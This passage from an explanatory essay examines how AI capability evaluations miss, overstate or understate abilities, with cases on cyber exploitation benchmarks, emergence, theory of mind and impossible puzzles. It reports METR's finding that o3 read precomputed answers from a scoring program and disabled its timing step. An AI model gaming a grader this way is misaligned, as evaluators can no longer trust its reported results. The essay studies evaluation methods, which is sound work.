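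Developers can't easily work out in advance what to test, either. According to the abstract of *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a model's average prediction error follows regular laws, but its specific abilities do not. Some discoveries also have to wait until someone tries a new technique. Matuschak's other example is step-by-step written reasoning, which researchers discovered long after OpenAI developed GPT-3.

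### Base models that name their authors

Some users of GPT-4's base model reported that it could tell who had written a text. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, tried it as a writing assistant, and the character the model was playing repeatedly insisted that Drexler had written the text. In another case, a fairly well-known Haskell programmer gave the model two draft paragraphs of a blog post. After about two rounds, it produced a link to her drafts repository that included her name.

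Both stories are second-hand, and neither includes a count of the model's wrong guesses. They also don't show that the model recognized anyone's prose style. Few people write about Drexler's subjects, and few well-known programmers blog about Haskell, so the model may have identified each writer from the topic alone.

A controlled test would use new, unpublished passages by many authors, with names and the authors' references to their own work removed. Several authors would write about each subject, so that the topic alone could not identify them. The tester would count every guess and compare the model with a simple program that identifies authors only by how often they use common words. Neither story has controls like these, so the two stories are a reason to run the test but little evidence that a model can identify authors from style.

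An ordinary evaluation could miss a model's ability to guess who someone is. Most evaluations give a chat model a defined task, but these guesses appeared when a base model was free to continue a text in any way. Later training also often makes models reluctant to make such guesses.

### Claude Mythos Preview's security skills

Amodei's worry about cyberattacks nearly came true at his own company, Anthropic, about three years later, but the company noticed the model's cyberattack ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview dates the first internal version to February 24, 2026. The company announced the model on April 7, so it had found and measured the ability within six weeks of giving its staff access. A month before the announcement, it had described its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, as much better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting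 them.

Anthropic's existing tests were nearly useless for measuring the new model, because it scored close to the maximum on most of them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two harder benchmarks that university researchers completed after the announcement. An exploit is a working way to take advantage of a flaw. The table combines the benchmark results with those of earlier tests by Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

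| Test | Run by | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws, in several hundred attempts | Anthropic | 181 | 2 |
| ExploitGym: known flaws exploited as intended, out of 898 | Anthropic | 157 | 15 |
| ExploitBench: known flaws that let the model run any code it chose, out of 41 | Anthropic | 21 | 0 |
| Average progress in a simulated attack of 32 steps | AISI | 22 | 16 |

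A model could do well on known flaws by remembering what people had written about them, so Anthropic also looked for flaws that nobody had reported. Carlini and colleagues describe a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total, and also got several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. A tester who could afford only a few runs might have concluded that the model couldn't find it.

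Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

Outsiders could not check most of the findings at first, because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic kept the details secret. It published digital fingerprints of some of its reports so people could later confirm that it had not changed them. It also hired security professionals to review 198 reports, and in 89% of cases they gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model had.

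The AI Security Institute (AISI) provides more independent results. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a 32-step simulated takeover of a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and its performance was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. But the network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

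The model did not complete a second simulation, called Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the part involving ordinary office computers. AISI later reported that the April version of the model completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all 10. If the earlier attempts used a less developed version, the model may have improved since then. Either way, the first result was a poor guide to the capabilities of the model partners would receive.

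### How much of the jump was new

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines about fifteen security benchmarks into a single index. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equally good, partly because they were looking at results from an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the top of the older benchmarks.

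The index mostly measures how well models exploit flaws. Epoch AI considers it unclear how much better the model is at finding them. Reports of serious flaws from 21 major organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also offering its partners up to $100 million worth of access to the model, which greatly increased the amount of searching. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

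There is some evidence that they would have. The security company AISLE found that even small public models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognizing a flaw is probably easier than finding it in a large program. Opus 4.6 had already reported 112 flaws in Firefox, all of them real. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already searched. The program's lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos Preview was much better than those tools.

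One of Anthropic's internal tests offers a fairer comparison, giving each model one run at each of roughly 7,000 starting points in open-source programs. Opus 4.6 caused at most about 275 crashes in the two mildest categories, against 595 for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview also took complete control of ten programs, while Opus 4.6 took control of none. So the older Opus 4.6 had much of Mythos Preview's ability to find weaknesses but very little of its ability to exploit them. Some of the skill that seemed new in April 2026 probably existed already, but people had not yet used it on this scale.

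### Whether general progress explains the skill

Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's security skills to general improvements and says only that it did not "explicitly" train the model for them. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* omits that qualifier and states that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks. Anthropic's wording leaves open the possibility that a broader set of programming tasks included security exercises.

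The system card doesn't show whether the model was trained to find flaws, because it describes the training data only as a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and text from other models. The model can't have remembered flaws that nobody had reported, but it could have learned to find them by training on thousands of similar ones.

Some evidence fits Anthropic's explanation. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates, from an index of many general benchmarks, that the model's overall ability also improved much faster than usual. If general ability was about six months ahead of its trend, we would expect a lead in security of roughly the seven months estimated. However, the two estimates use different benchmarks and trends, and coding ability may influence both.

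A later model makes the explanation look incomplete. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, says the model was "not specifically trained for cyber tasks" and that any cyber skill it has "likely reflects general capability gains". Opus 5 did better in security tests than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, as expected from general gains. But it was substantially worse at exploiting flaws than Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, even though it was comparable to Mythos 5 on many other tests and sometimes better.

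The gap in security skill between two models with similar general scores suggests that general ability alone doesn't determine security skill. Exploitation could depend on some ability that the general tests barely measure, or the two models' training could have included different amounts of relevant material. Anthropic could distinguish these explanations by training smaller models with and without security material, but it has published no such experiment. Its use of the word "likely" suggests that it is also inferring the cause.

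Opus 5's training data also runs to May 2026, and security researchers had been discussing Mythos Preview's discoveries for weeks by then. The data may therefore contain lessons from the earlier model's work, even if nobody deliberately included them.

### Drawing with a programming library

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said in an interview that Claude Opus can draw portraits, animals and landscapes if asked to use OpenCV, a library of image-processing functions. The AI Corner's *Anthropic Deleted 80% of Claude Code's Prompt. It Got Smarter* quotes him as saying, "We didn't train the model to draw," and reports that the discovery spread among Anthropic's staff as a curiosity.

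The interview was probably the one at Y Combinator's Startup School in late July 2026. Daring Fireball's *Boris Cherny on Trying to Get Claude Code to Rewrite the Claude* (2026) quotes that event, and both accounts include the same story about an experiment that had been running for just over two weeks. Opus 5 had come out the day before the event, but Cherny said only "Opus", so his colleagues may have noticed the ability in an earlier version.

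The only evidence here is a single remark from someone who works for the developer, with no success rate. The claim is plausible, because Bubeck and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 could draw a recognizable unicorn in code. Models trained only on text and code also composed simple pictures in the AM-Bench drawing tests, and Opus was probably trained on many programs that use OpenCV. The reported quality of the drawings is new, but nobody seems to have measured it.

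Cherny uses the term "product overhang" for cases where a model can do something but no product lets people use that ability. His example is older Claude models, which could write whole files of code while the products built on them only completed single lines or answered questions. Even a large number of users would not discover such an ability, because the software around the model keeps them from using it.

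To find such obstacles, his team deletes Claude Code's standing instructions with each new model, watches where the model fails and restores only the lines that fix a failure. Many of the old instructions corrected mistakes that newer models no longer make. An engineer on Bun, the software that Claude Code runs on, similarly asked each new generation of models to rewrite Bun in another programming language. Earlier models failed, but Opus 5 finished in 11 days, with some guidance and a large set of existing tests to check its work. Repeating a failed task is an easy way to notice a new ability soon after it appears, but only if somebody has already thought of the task.

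### Old ciphers and new users

In autumn 2026, people with little training in codebreaking began to solve historical ciphers with general-purpose models. *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, describes how Carter Church, a 27-year-old engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The model took six hours to decode the letter's two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters, which give the positions of French and allied troops.

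Church gave the model a single prompt and a single image, according to Tyson's *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 217-year-old Napoleonic code in just six hours* (2026). The image was a blurry reproduction from a 1969 French army journal. The model had to copy out the signs before it could decipher them, and different specialists normally do these two jobs, according to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026). A test of either skill alone would not have shown that the model could combine them.

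The task was easier than the letter's age suggests. The letter was in an online archive, where few people had paid attention to it, and a person without digital tools might have needed weeks to do the work. Church said that AI mostly brings "persistence". A typical evaluation that stopped the model after a few minutes would therefore have missed the ability.

These results are unusually easy to check. Take a simple cipher that replaces each of the 26 letters with another. It has 26! possible keys, which is about 88 bits of uncertainty. Ordinary English has roughly 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter, so the length of text that normally leaves only one sensible reading is about

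88 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters

The Napoleonic cipher had more kinds of signs, so it needs a longer text to confirm a key, but a wrong key would still be very unlikely to turn two dozen lines into coherent military French. Church also asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify the solution. In another case, Tech Times UK's *GPT-6 Astra Cracks a 108-Year-Old WW1 Cipher* (2026) reports that a developer called Prinz used the model to decode a German radio message, and that its contents matched naval records from 1918.

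Tomokiyo compiled his list to record unsolved ciphers, so it works like a test set that nobody designed for AI. He said in October that people had used AI to crack most of the ciphers on it since mid-September, some of them with Anthropic's models. Luck is an unlikely explanation for that many successes. The remaining ciphers may stay unsolved for years because there is less relevant data to help a model.

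When a cipher had no published solution, the models probably didn't solve it from memory. But no one has shown that OpenAI and Anthropic didn't train their models on ciphers. Cipher puzzles would suit reinforcement learning, because a program can create any number of them and check the answers automatically. So although the solutions are strong evidence that the models can solve ciphers, they are almost no evidence of whether the developers planned this ability.

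### Estimating how many abilities remain unfound

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. In principle, the same method could estimate how many unexpected abilities a model has. If users find n₁ abilities, a company's testers independently find n₂, and m are on both lists, the estimated total is

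N = n₁ · n₂ / m

If one group lists 40 abilities, the other lists 30, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 100. The two groups together would have found 58, leaving an estimated 42 undiscovered.

The method underestimates the total if both groups try the same things. Suppose their shared interests raise the overlap to 24. The estimate drops to 50, of which the two groups have found 46, so the search looks almost complete although the model hasn't changed. Users and testers probably share many interests, since both try programming and writing long before they try historical ciphers. It is also unclear what to count as one ability. Reading a blurry scan and breaking a code could be two abilities, or parts of one.

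Published cases don't list all the tasks people tried. People announce that a model has solved a cipher, but they rarely report the unusual tasks it failed. A long period without new discoveries could mean either that few undiscovered abilities remain or that people have stopped trying unusual tasks. Companies could learn more by recording every unusual task their staff try, including the failures, and repeating those tasks on each new model.

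Anthropic and OpenAI could also count the security exercises, drawing programs and solved ciphers in their training data and publish the totals without releasing the text, much as Briakou and colleagues did for translations in PaLM's data. Searching the training text can overturn a claim that a model acquired a skill without being trained on it, as happened with Google's claim about Bengali.

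## Re-tests that changed the verdict on a claimed capability

Several well-known claims about what language models can do changed after someone searched the training data, scored the same answers differently or altered the questions. Re-tests have changed claims about what models can't do just as easily.

### A language that was in the training data

In April 2023, the American television show *60 Minutes* said that a Google program had adapted on its own to Bengali, a language "which it was not trained to know". In the transcript, CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, Google executive James Manyika adds that after very little prompting the program could "translate all of Bengali".

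The program was PaLM, and Google's paper about it listed Bengali among its training languages. BuzzFeed News reported that Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, had pointed this out. Bengali made up only 0.026% of the training data, but the data had 780 billion tokens, so about 200 million of them were Bengali. Even at five tokens to a word, that is as much text as 400 long novels.

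Google replied that it had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. A spokesperson said the company had trained the model to complete sentences in many languages, and the model had learned to translate on its own. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2022), had earlier made a stronger claim, telling a developers' conference that PaLM had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English". A month after the broadcast, Briakou and colleagues reported finding 43,046 Bengali sentences or passages alongside an English translation in PaLM's training data. Their matching software makes mistakes, but Pichai's statement would be true only if every one of those matches were wrong.

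PaLM could translate Bengali, though "all of Bengali" was an exaggeration. When it translated Wikipedia sentences from English into Bengali, it scored 27.8 out of 100 with the standard prompt and 47.2 with five worked examples. It scored 70.7 in French with five examples, although scores in different languages are only roughly comparable. The search of the data therefore changed the explanation of the ability but did not change the verdict on whether PaLM had it.

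The closest thing to a direct test of the television claim found evidence against it. Briakou and colleagues trained a model with eight billion weights after removing nearly all the non-English text they could detect. It could still translate into English from some widely used languages, but only those written in the Latin alphabet, which Bengali does not use. Removing only the translated pairs reduced translation quality less. Across 29 less common languages, including Bengali, the average score for translating into English with five examples fell from 6.6 to 5.0 BLEU points. Google's narrower claim may therefore be partly right, since PaLM could have learned much of its ability to translate Bengali from untranslated text.

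Training on a language is different from contamination with test questions, which makes the score wrong as well as the explanation. If a model has memorized a share c of the questions and answers the rest with accuracy a, its score is

s = c + (1 − c)a

If a model scores 70% on a test and has memorized 40% of the questions, it got only 50% of the others right. Removing exact copies doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model can also piece together an answer from similar questions it has seen, as Melanie Mitchell explains in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls this approximate retrieval.

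### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models could not do a task and larger ones could, and called such abilities emergent. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models until 68 billion. Nobody could have predicted the jump by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores, which suggested that a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

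In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring had produced most of these jumps. The arithmetic test gave credit only for a completely correct answer, so small errors compounded as they do when a model copies a long string. If each digit is independently right with probability p, an answer of L digits is right with probability pᴸ, while the average number of wrong digits is L(1 − p). For a ten-digit answer, this gives:

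| Chance that each digit is right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

When a model's per-digit accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.80, its wrong digits fall by more than half, but its score changes little if only perfect answers count. The next rise, from 0.80 to 0.95, then looks like a breakthrough.

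To test this explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues gave two kinds of arithmetic problems to four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The larger models' scores jumped when only perfect answers counted, but scores improved smoothly with size when the same answers were graded by the number of wrong symbols.

The researchers also wrote more questions, because a short test usually misses rare successes. A model that gets one sum in 1,000 right will score zero on a 100-question test about 90% of the time. On the longer tests, even the smallest model did better than chance, so its earlier score of zero was a false negative.

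The pattern extended beyond arithmetic. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing measures, one requiring an exact match with the correct text and the other giving a point only if the model rated the correct option highest. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for the probability the model assigned to the right option.

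Wei and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that exact matching could hide gradual progress. They had also found that small models' underlying predictions improved while their scores stayed flat. But they considered this an incomplete explanation, and some later studies support them:

- *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on two sets of examination questions. Even on continuous measures, performance began to improve only after the models' average prediction error had fallen below a certain level.
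- *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in the random choices made during training. Their results on addition fell into two separate clusters, even on a continuous measure, so luck may help decide whether a model of a given size learns to add.
- *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes at the same point in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary.

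The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also criticizes the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps across BIG-Bench. The formula divides a model family's total improvement by the typical change from one model to the next. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the result is 85/10 = 8.5, which is too low to count as emergence even though the last step looks like a clear jump.

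The dispute was still open in October 2026, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*. Schaeffer and colleagues established that a jump in an all-or-nothing score is not enough to show a jump in the model's underlying ability. They did not show that every ability develops gradually, and the newer evidence suggests that some do not.

### Gradual progress and sudden usefulness

Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports that Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, defended the original measure by arguing that only the right answer matters in arithmetic. This is a good argument about usefulness, because an invoice with nine correct digits out of ten is still wrong.

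Suppose that a correct answer is worth b to a user and a wrong one costs c. If P is the chance that the whole answer is right, the model is worth using when

P > c / (b + c)

If a mistake costs nine times as much as a correct answer is worth, the probability of a correct answer, P, must exceed 0.9 for the user to make a profit. For a ten-digit answer, this requires the model to get each digit right about 98.95% of the time. A model with 98% accuracy per digit would lose the user money and one with 99% would make a small profit, so an improvement of one percentage point would make a useless tool useful to the user.

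The threshold is much lower when mistakes matter little and are easy to recognize, as in many cyberattacks. A model that is right 11% of the time is useless for accounting but may be good enough for an attacker, who needs about nine attempts on average to succeed. Reporting the success rate for each step as well as for the whole task gives some warning in both cases, but it doesn't fully solve the prediction problem. Computer scientist Tianshi Li told Quanta Magazine that the Stanford work doesn't explain how to predict which measures will improve abruptly, or when.

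### Stories about what other people believe

Psychologists test theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think, with stories about false beliefs. In one, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag and can't see inside it, but she reads the label. To answer correctly that Sam expects chocolate, a child has to set aside their own knowledge that the bag contains popcorn.

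In February 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that a late version of GPT-3 had solved 93% of a set of false-belief problems, about as many as nine-year-old children solve. He suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning language. The same month, another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, tested the model on slightly altered versions of the stories. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", but the bag is transparent, so she can see the popcorn. The model still answered that she believed the bag was full of chocolate. It seems to have followed the usual pattern of such stories without taking account of what Sam could see.

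Kosinski's final version, published in 2024, used a much stricter test. He wrote 40 new problems, each in eight variants, some of which gave the character a true belief. A model had to get all eight variants right to pass a problem. A model that guessed between the two possible contents would pass one problem in 256 on average, and one that always answered with the label would fail. The model that had scored 93% now scored 20%. GPT-4 scored 75%, about the same as six-year-olds.

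Mitchell and Martha Lewis found a similar weakness in tests of analogy, where GPT-3 had matched or beaten people on several benchmarks. In a typical problem, "abc" changes to "abd" and the solver must change "pqrs" in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell gave people and GPT models the same problems in an invented alphabet, with some letters reordered or with symbols instead of letters. According to Mitchell's lecture, people did about as well as before, but the models did much worse.

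Games avoid some of the problems with familiar stories. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models and people played 150 rounds of a game as an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk. The employer, a computer program, chose whether to inspect. It tracked the employee's choices and allowed for how its own choices might influence them. In a second condition, the researchers asked some models to predict the employer's next choice before making their own. The table gives the average payoff per round.

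| Player | Ordinary prompt | Prediction first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | not tested |
| People | 0.55 | not tested |

GPT-4.1 did far worse than people with the ordinary prompt, but asking it to predict the employer's choice closed the gap. DeepSeek and Gemini also earned much more when asked for predictions, but a latent ability to read the opponent doesn't explain their gains, because DeepSeek predicted the employer's choices no better than chance and Gemini did worse than chance. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek had chosen to work in only about 1% of rounds, which made it an easy target for an employer that tracks past choices. The new prompt may have helped mainly by breaking this pattern. The case for a latent ability is stronger for GPT-4.1, which did predict better than chance.

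GPT-5's results are more impressive. In a version of rock, paper, scissors against programs of three levels of sophistication, it scored higher than people at every level and did best against the most sophisticated program. The game replaced the names of the moves with the letters J, Q and Z, so GPT-5 probably wasn't relying on remembered advice about playing rock. But the conditions favoured GPT-5, which received a record of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had to remember the rounds and choose within three seconds.

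A player can also beat a program by noticing and exploiting a regular pattern in its moves, without thinking of it as having beliefs. Sohail and colleagues found that a mathematical model of reasoning about an opponent fitted GPT-5's choices best. This evidence is indirect, because they could not examine GPT-5's internal calculations. The re-tests have shown that the early story scores greatly overstated what GPT-3 could do, and that GPT-5 can respond to an opponent in ways that a memorized story can't explain.

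### Right answers by the wrong route

A model may also score well in a way the test's designer did not intend. In June 2025, METR described an example in which OpenAI's o3 was asked to make a program run faster while keeping its results correct. o3 wrote code that searched the scoring program for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned it. The code also disabled a step that the scorer needed to measure the running time properly.

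The remarkable improvement in speed indicated by o3's score was a false positive, because o3 had exploited a flaw in the scoring program. To do this, o3 had worked out how an unfamiliar program operated and how to defeat it, a skill the test was not designed to measure. The exploit spoiled the result, but it is also a discovery for someone looking for unexpected abilities.

Other unintended routes don't involve tampering. ARC is a set of visual puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. An early version of o3 scored 87.5% on 100 of these puzzles. Mitchell's group gave o3 and two other reasoning models simpler puzzles from ConceptARC, each built around one concept, such as inside and outside. The group asked the models to state the rule as well as produce the grid.

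When the models produced the correct grid, they stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time. Their other rules were either wrong or fitted the examples without using the concept the puzzle was about. People who got the grid right stated the intended rule about 90% of the time. If a model and a person both solved 80% of the puzzles, the model would have solved about 56% of all the puzzles with the intended rule, and the person about 72%.

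The format may be one source of unintended rules. The models received the colours as numbers, with 0 for black, 1 for blue and so on, so they could look for patterns in the numbers that a person looking at the picture would not see. The 30% figure is only an estimate of how often models used unintended rules, because a model's stated rule may not describe how it produced the grid. An unintended rule is not always bad, but it becomes a problem when it fails on a new puzzle that the intended rule would solve.

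### Claims of inability that did not last

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Beyond a certain number of disks, the models' accuracy fell to zero. The researchers took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning, and news coverage often presented it as proof that the models could not really reason.

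Alex Lawsen published a reply within days. His clearest objection concerned another of the puzzles, in which pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. With a boat that holds three, no solution exists for six or more pairs. The study included such cases and marked the models wrong for failing to solve them, so those scores don't measure the models' ability.

Lawsen's objection to the Tower of Hanoi results was that the test required a complete list of moves. The shortest solution for n disks has

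2ⁿ − 1 moves

so 15 disks need 32,767. At about five tokens a move, the list takes some 164,000 tokens, and the test allowed 64,000. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one.

This reverses only part of the original verdict. The models also failed with ten disks, which need just 1,023 moves and about 5,000 tokens, so the token limit can't be the whole explanation. Some of the remaining failures probably came from counting only perfect answers as correct, because even a very low error rate makes a mistake likely somewhere in 1,023 moves. Lawsen's test was small and informal, and the program for this puzzle is in many textbooks, so a model could have written it from memory. The results suggest that the models knew a method for solving the puzzle but could not reliably write out a thousand moves without a mistake.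 Whether that counts as an inability to reason depends on whether reasoning is defined to include long, error-free execution.

In an older case, GPT-3's developers found that it did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They suggested that the cause might be the way they had trained it or its design, which made it read text in one direction. As Wei and colleagues recount, PaLM later beat chance without the design changes that GPT-3's developers had proposed, though only the version with 540 billion weights did so, not the one with 62 billion. GPT-3 may have lacked the ability, so its score was not necessarily a false negative, but the explanation had wrongly implied that larger models of the same kind would fail too.

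### Checks that would have caught these errors

The original researchers or their critics could have checked for each of these mistakes at the time, though no check is perfect.

| Claim | Check | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned this without being taught | Search the training text for the skill and for partial examples of it | Outsiders seldom have the text, and search software makes mistakes |
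| The ability appeared suddenly | Score the same answers with partial credit, and use enough questions to detect rare successes | Partial credit doesn't show whether the answers are good enough to use |
| The model understands what others believe | Change the story so that the familiar answer becomes wrong | Published variants can end up in later training data |
| The model solved the task as intended | Read its work on a sample of successes, and keep the scoring program out of its reach | Written explanations may not match what the model did |
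| The model can't do the task | Confirm that every question has a solution that fits the limits, then try another answer format | The new format may test an easier skill |

Most of these checks take little work. Schaeffer and colleagues re-scored answers they already had, and Ullman changed only a few words in each story. A tester with little time could start by reading some of the model's successes and failures in full, which would reveal impossible puzzles, cut-off answers and attempts to defeat the scorer. Searching the training data is harder to arrange. For the Bengali claim, only Google could have done it before the claim aired on television.

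## What a capability evaluation can rule out

A model that completes a task in a well-controlled test can do that task, at least under those conditions. It may be able to do more with better prompts or tools, so its score is a lower bound on its ability, unless the score is a false positive like the one o3 got by exploiting a scoring program.

A failure doesn't set an upper bound in the same way. To get from "we did not find it" to "it cannot do it", an evaluator needs several further assumptions:

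- The tests included tasks that require the ability.
- The scoring would have recognized a success.
- The model made enough attempts for a rare success to appear.
- The model did not refuse or hold back.
- Nobody will later draw out more than the evaluator did, with better prompts, tools or fine-tuning.

The assumption about later users is the hardest to defend, because nobody knows which methods they will have. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI abilities, argues that a capability claim without the elicitation method is only a claim about "a testing configuration". Careful evaluators therefore report the conditions with a negative result, for example "no successes in 500 attempts, each with a web browser and 10 million tokens".

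### How much a run of failures shows

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails all n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the usual upper limit on p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true success rate were above this limit, the model would fail every attempt in fewer than 5% of such tests.

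| Attempts, all failures | Upper limit on the success rate | Successes in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A model that fails a task ten thousand times in a row in an evaluation could still succeed hundreds of times once a million people use it.

The limit also applies only to the kind of trial the evaluator ran. If a model fails without a web browser, for example, those failures don't limit how often it could succeed with one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar problem with models fine-tuned to sound warm. They made errors such as giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often, yet scored about the same on benchmarks as more reliable models. Thousands more benchmark questions of the same kind would probably not have revealed the difference.

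Repeating the same questions adds less evidence than the number of attempts suggests. If success depends entirely on the question, 100 attempts at each of 100 questions count as only 100 independent trials, and the upper limit on the success rate is 3% instead of 0.03%. Faulty scoring also raises the limit, which doubles to 6/n if scoring misses half of the successes.

### Forecasting from near misses

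The 3/n rule uses only the fact that every attempt failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) also measures how close each prompt came to succeeding. Even when a model almost never gives a certain output in response to a prompt, researchers can often calculate the small probability that it would.

They then looked at how this probability grows for the most effective prompt as the number of prompts increases. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n reaches. For large n, they found that it often follows roughly this pattern, where c and k are constants estimated from the test:

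−log Q(n) = c / nᵏ

For example, suppose the best of 100 prompts works once in 100 million tries and the best of 1,000 works once in 10,000 tries. The number of zeros in the number of tries has halved, from eight to four. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in prompts, the best of 10,000 will work once in 100 tries, and the best of 100,000 will work once in 10. An evaluator who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no successes.

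Jones and colleagues tested the method with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict how effective the most effective of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were off by much more than a factor of ten.

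The method assumes that later prompts resemble the test prompts, but Jones and colleagues point out that attackers adapt and users find new applications. The tests also mainly measured how often a model's safeguards would fail, not whether it had the underlying knowledge. The same mathematics could apply to latent capabilities that sometimes almost appear, but an ability that requires a new tool may produce no near misses to extrapolate from until the model has that tool.

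### The race between evaluators and the public

For a dangerous ability, it matters who finds it first. Suppose that one prompt in 100,000 reveals the ability. If evaluators run 10,000 independent tests, they find it with probability

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

If the public then sends a million prompts, the probability that someone finds the ability is about 99.995%. But if better elicitation raises the success rate of the evaluators' tests from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, their 10,000 tests have about the same probability of finding it. The result depends on the number of tests multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds, so evaluators can make up for running fewer tests by using better methods.

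This also shows how much reassurance a negative result should give. Say the evaluators initially thought there was a 20% chance that the model had the ability. If their tests would detect it with probability d and they find nothing, the chance falls to

0.2(1 − d) / (1 − 0.2d)

With the ordinary tests, d is 0.095 and the chance falls only to 18.5%. With the better elicitation, it falls almost to zero.

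These figures are valid only if the tests are independent, which is rarely true. Members of one team tend to think of similar prompts and use the same tools. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they share a blind spot, so that none of their tests could reveal the ability. Then d can't exceed 0.9, and the chance that the model has the ability can't fall below 2.4%, however many tests they run. For a weapons-related ability, that chance could still justify an expensive precaution.

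The public's prompts aren't independent either, because many people ask for the same things. But a million people with different jobs and interests are less likely to share a blind spot. Someone also has to notice what the model has done, and a user with an unrelated purpose may not.

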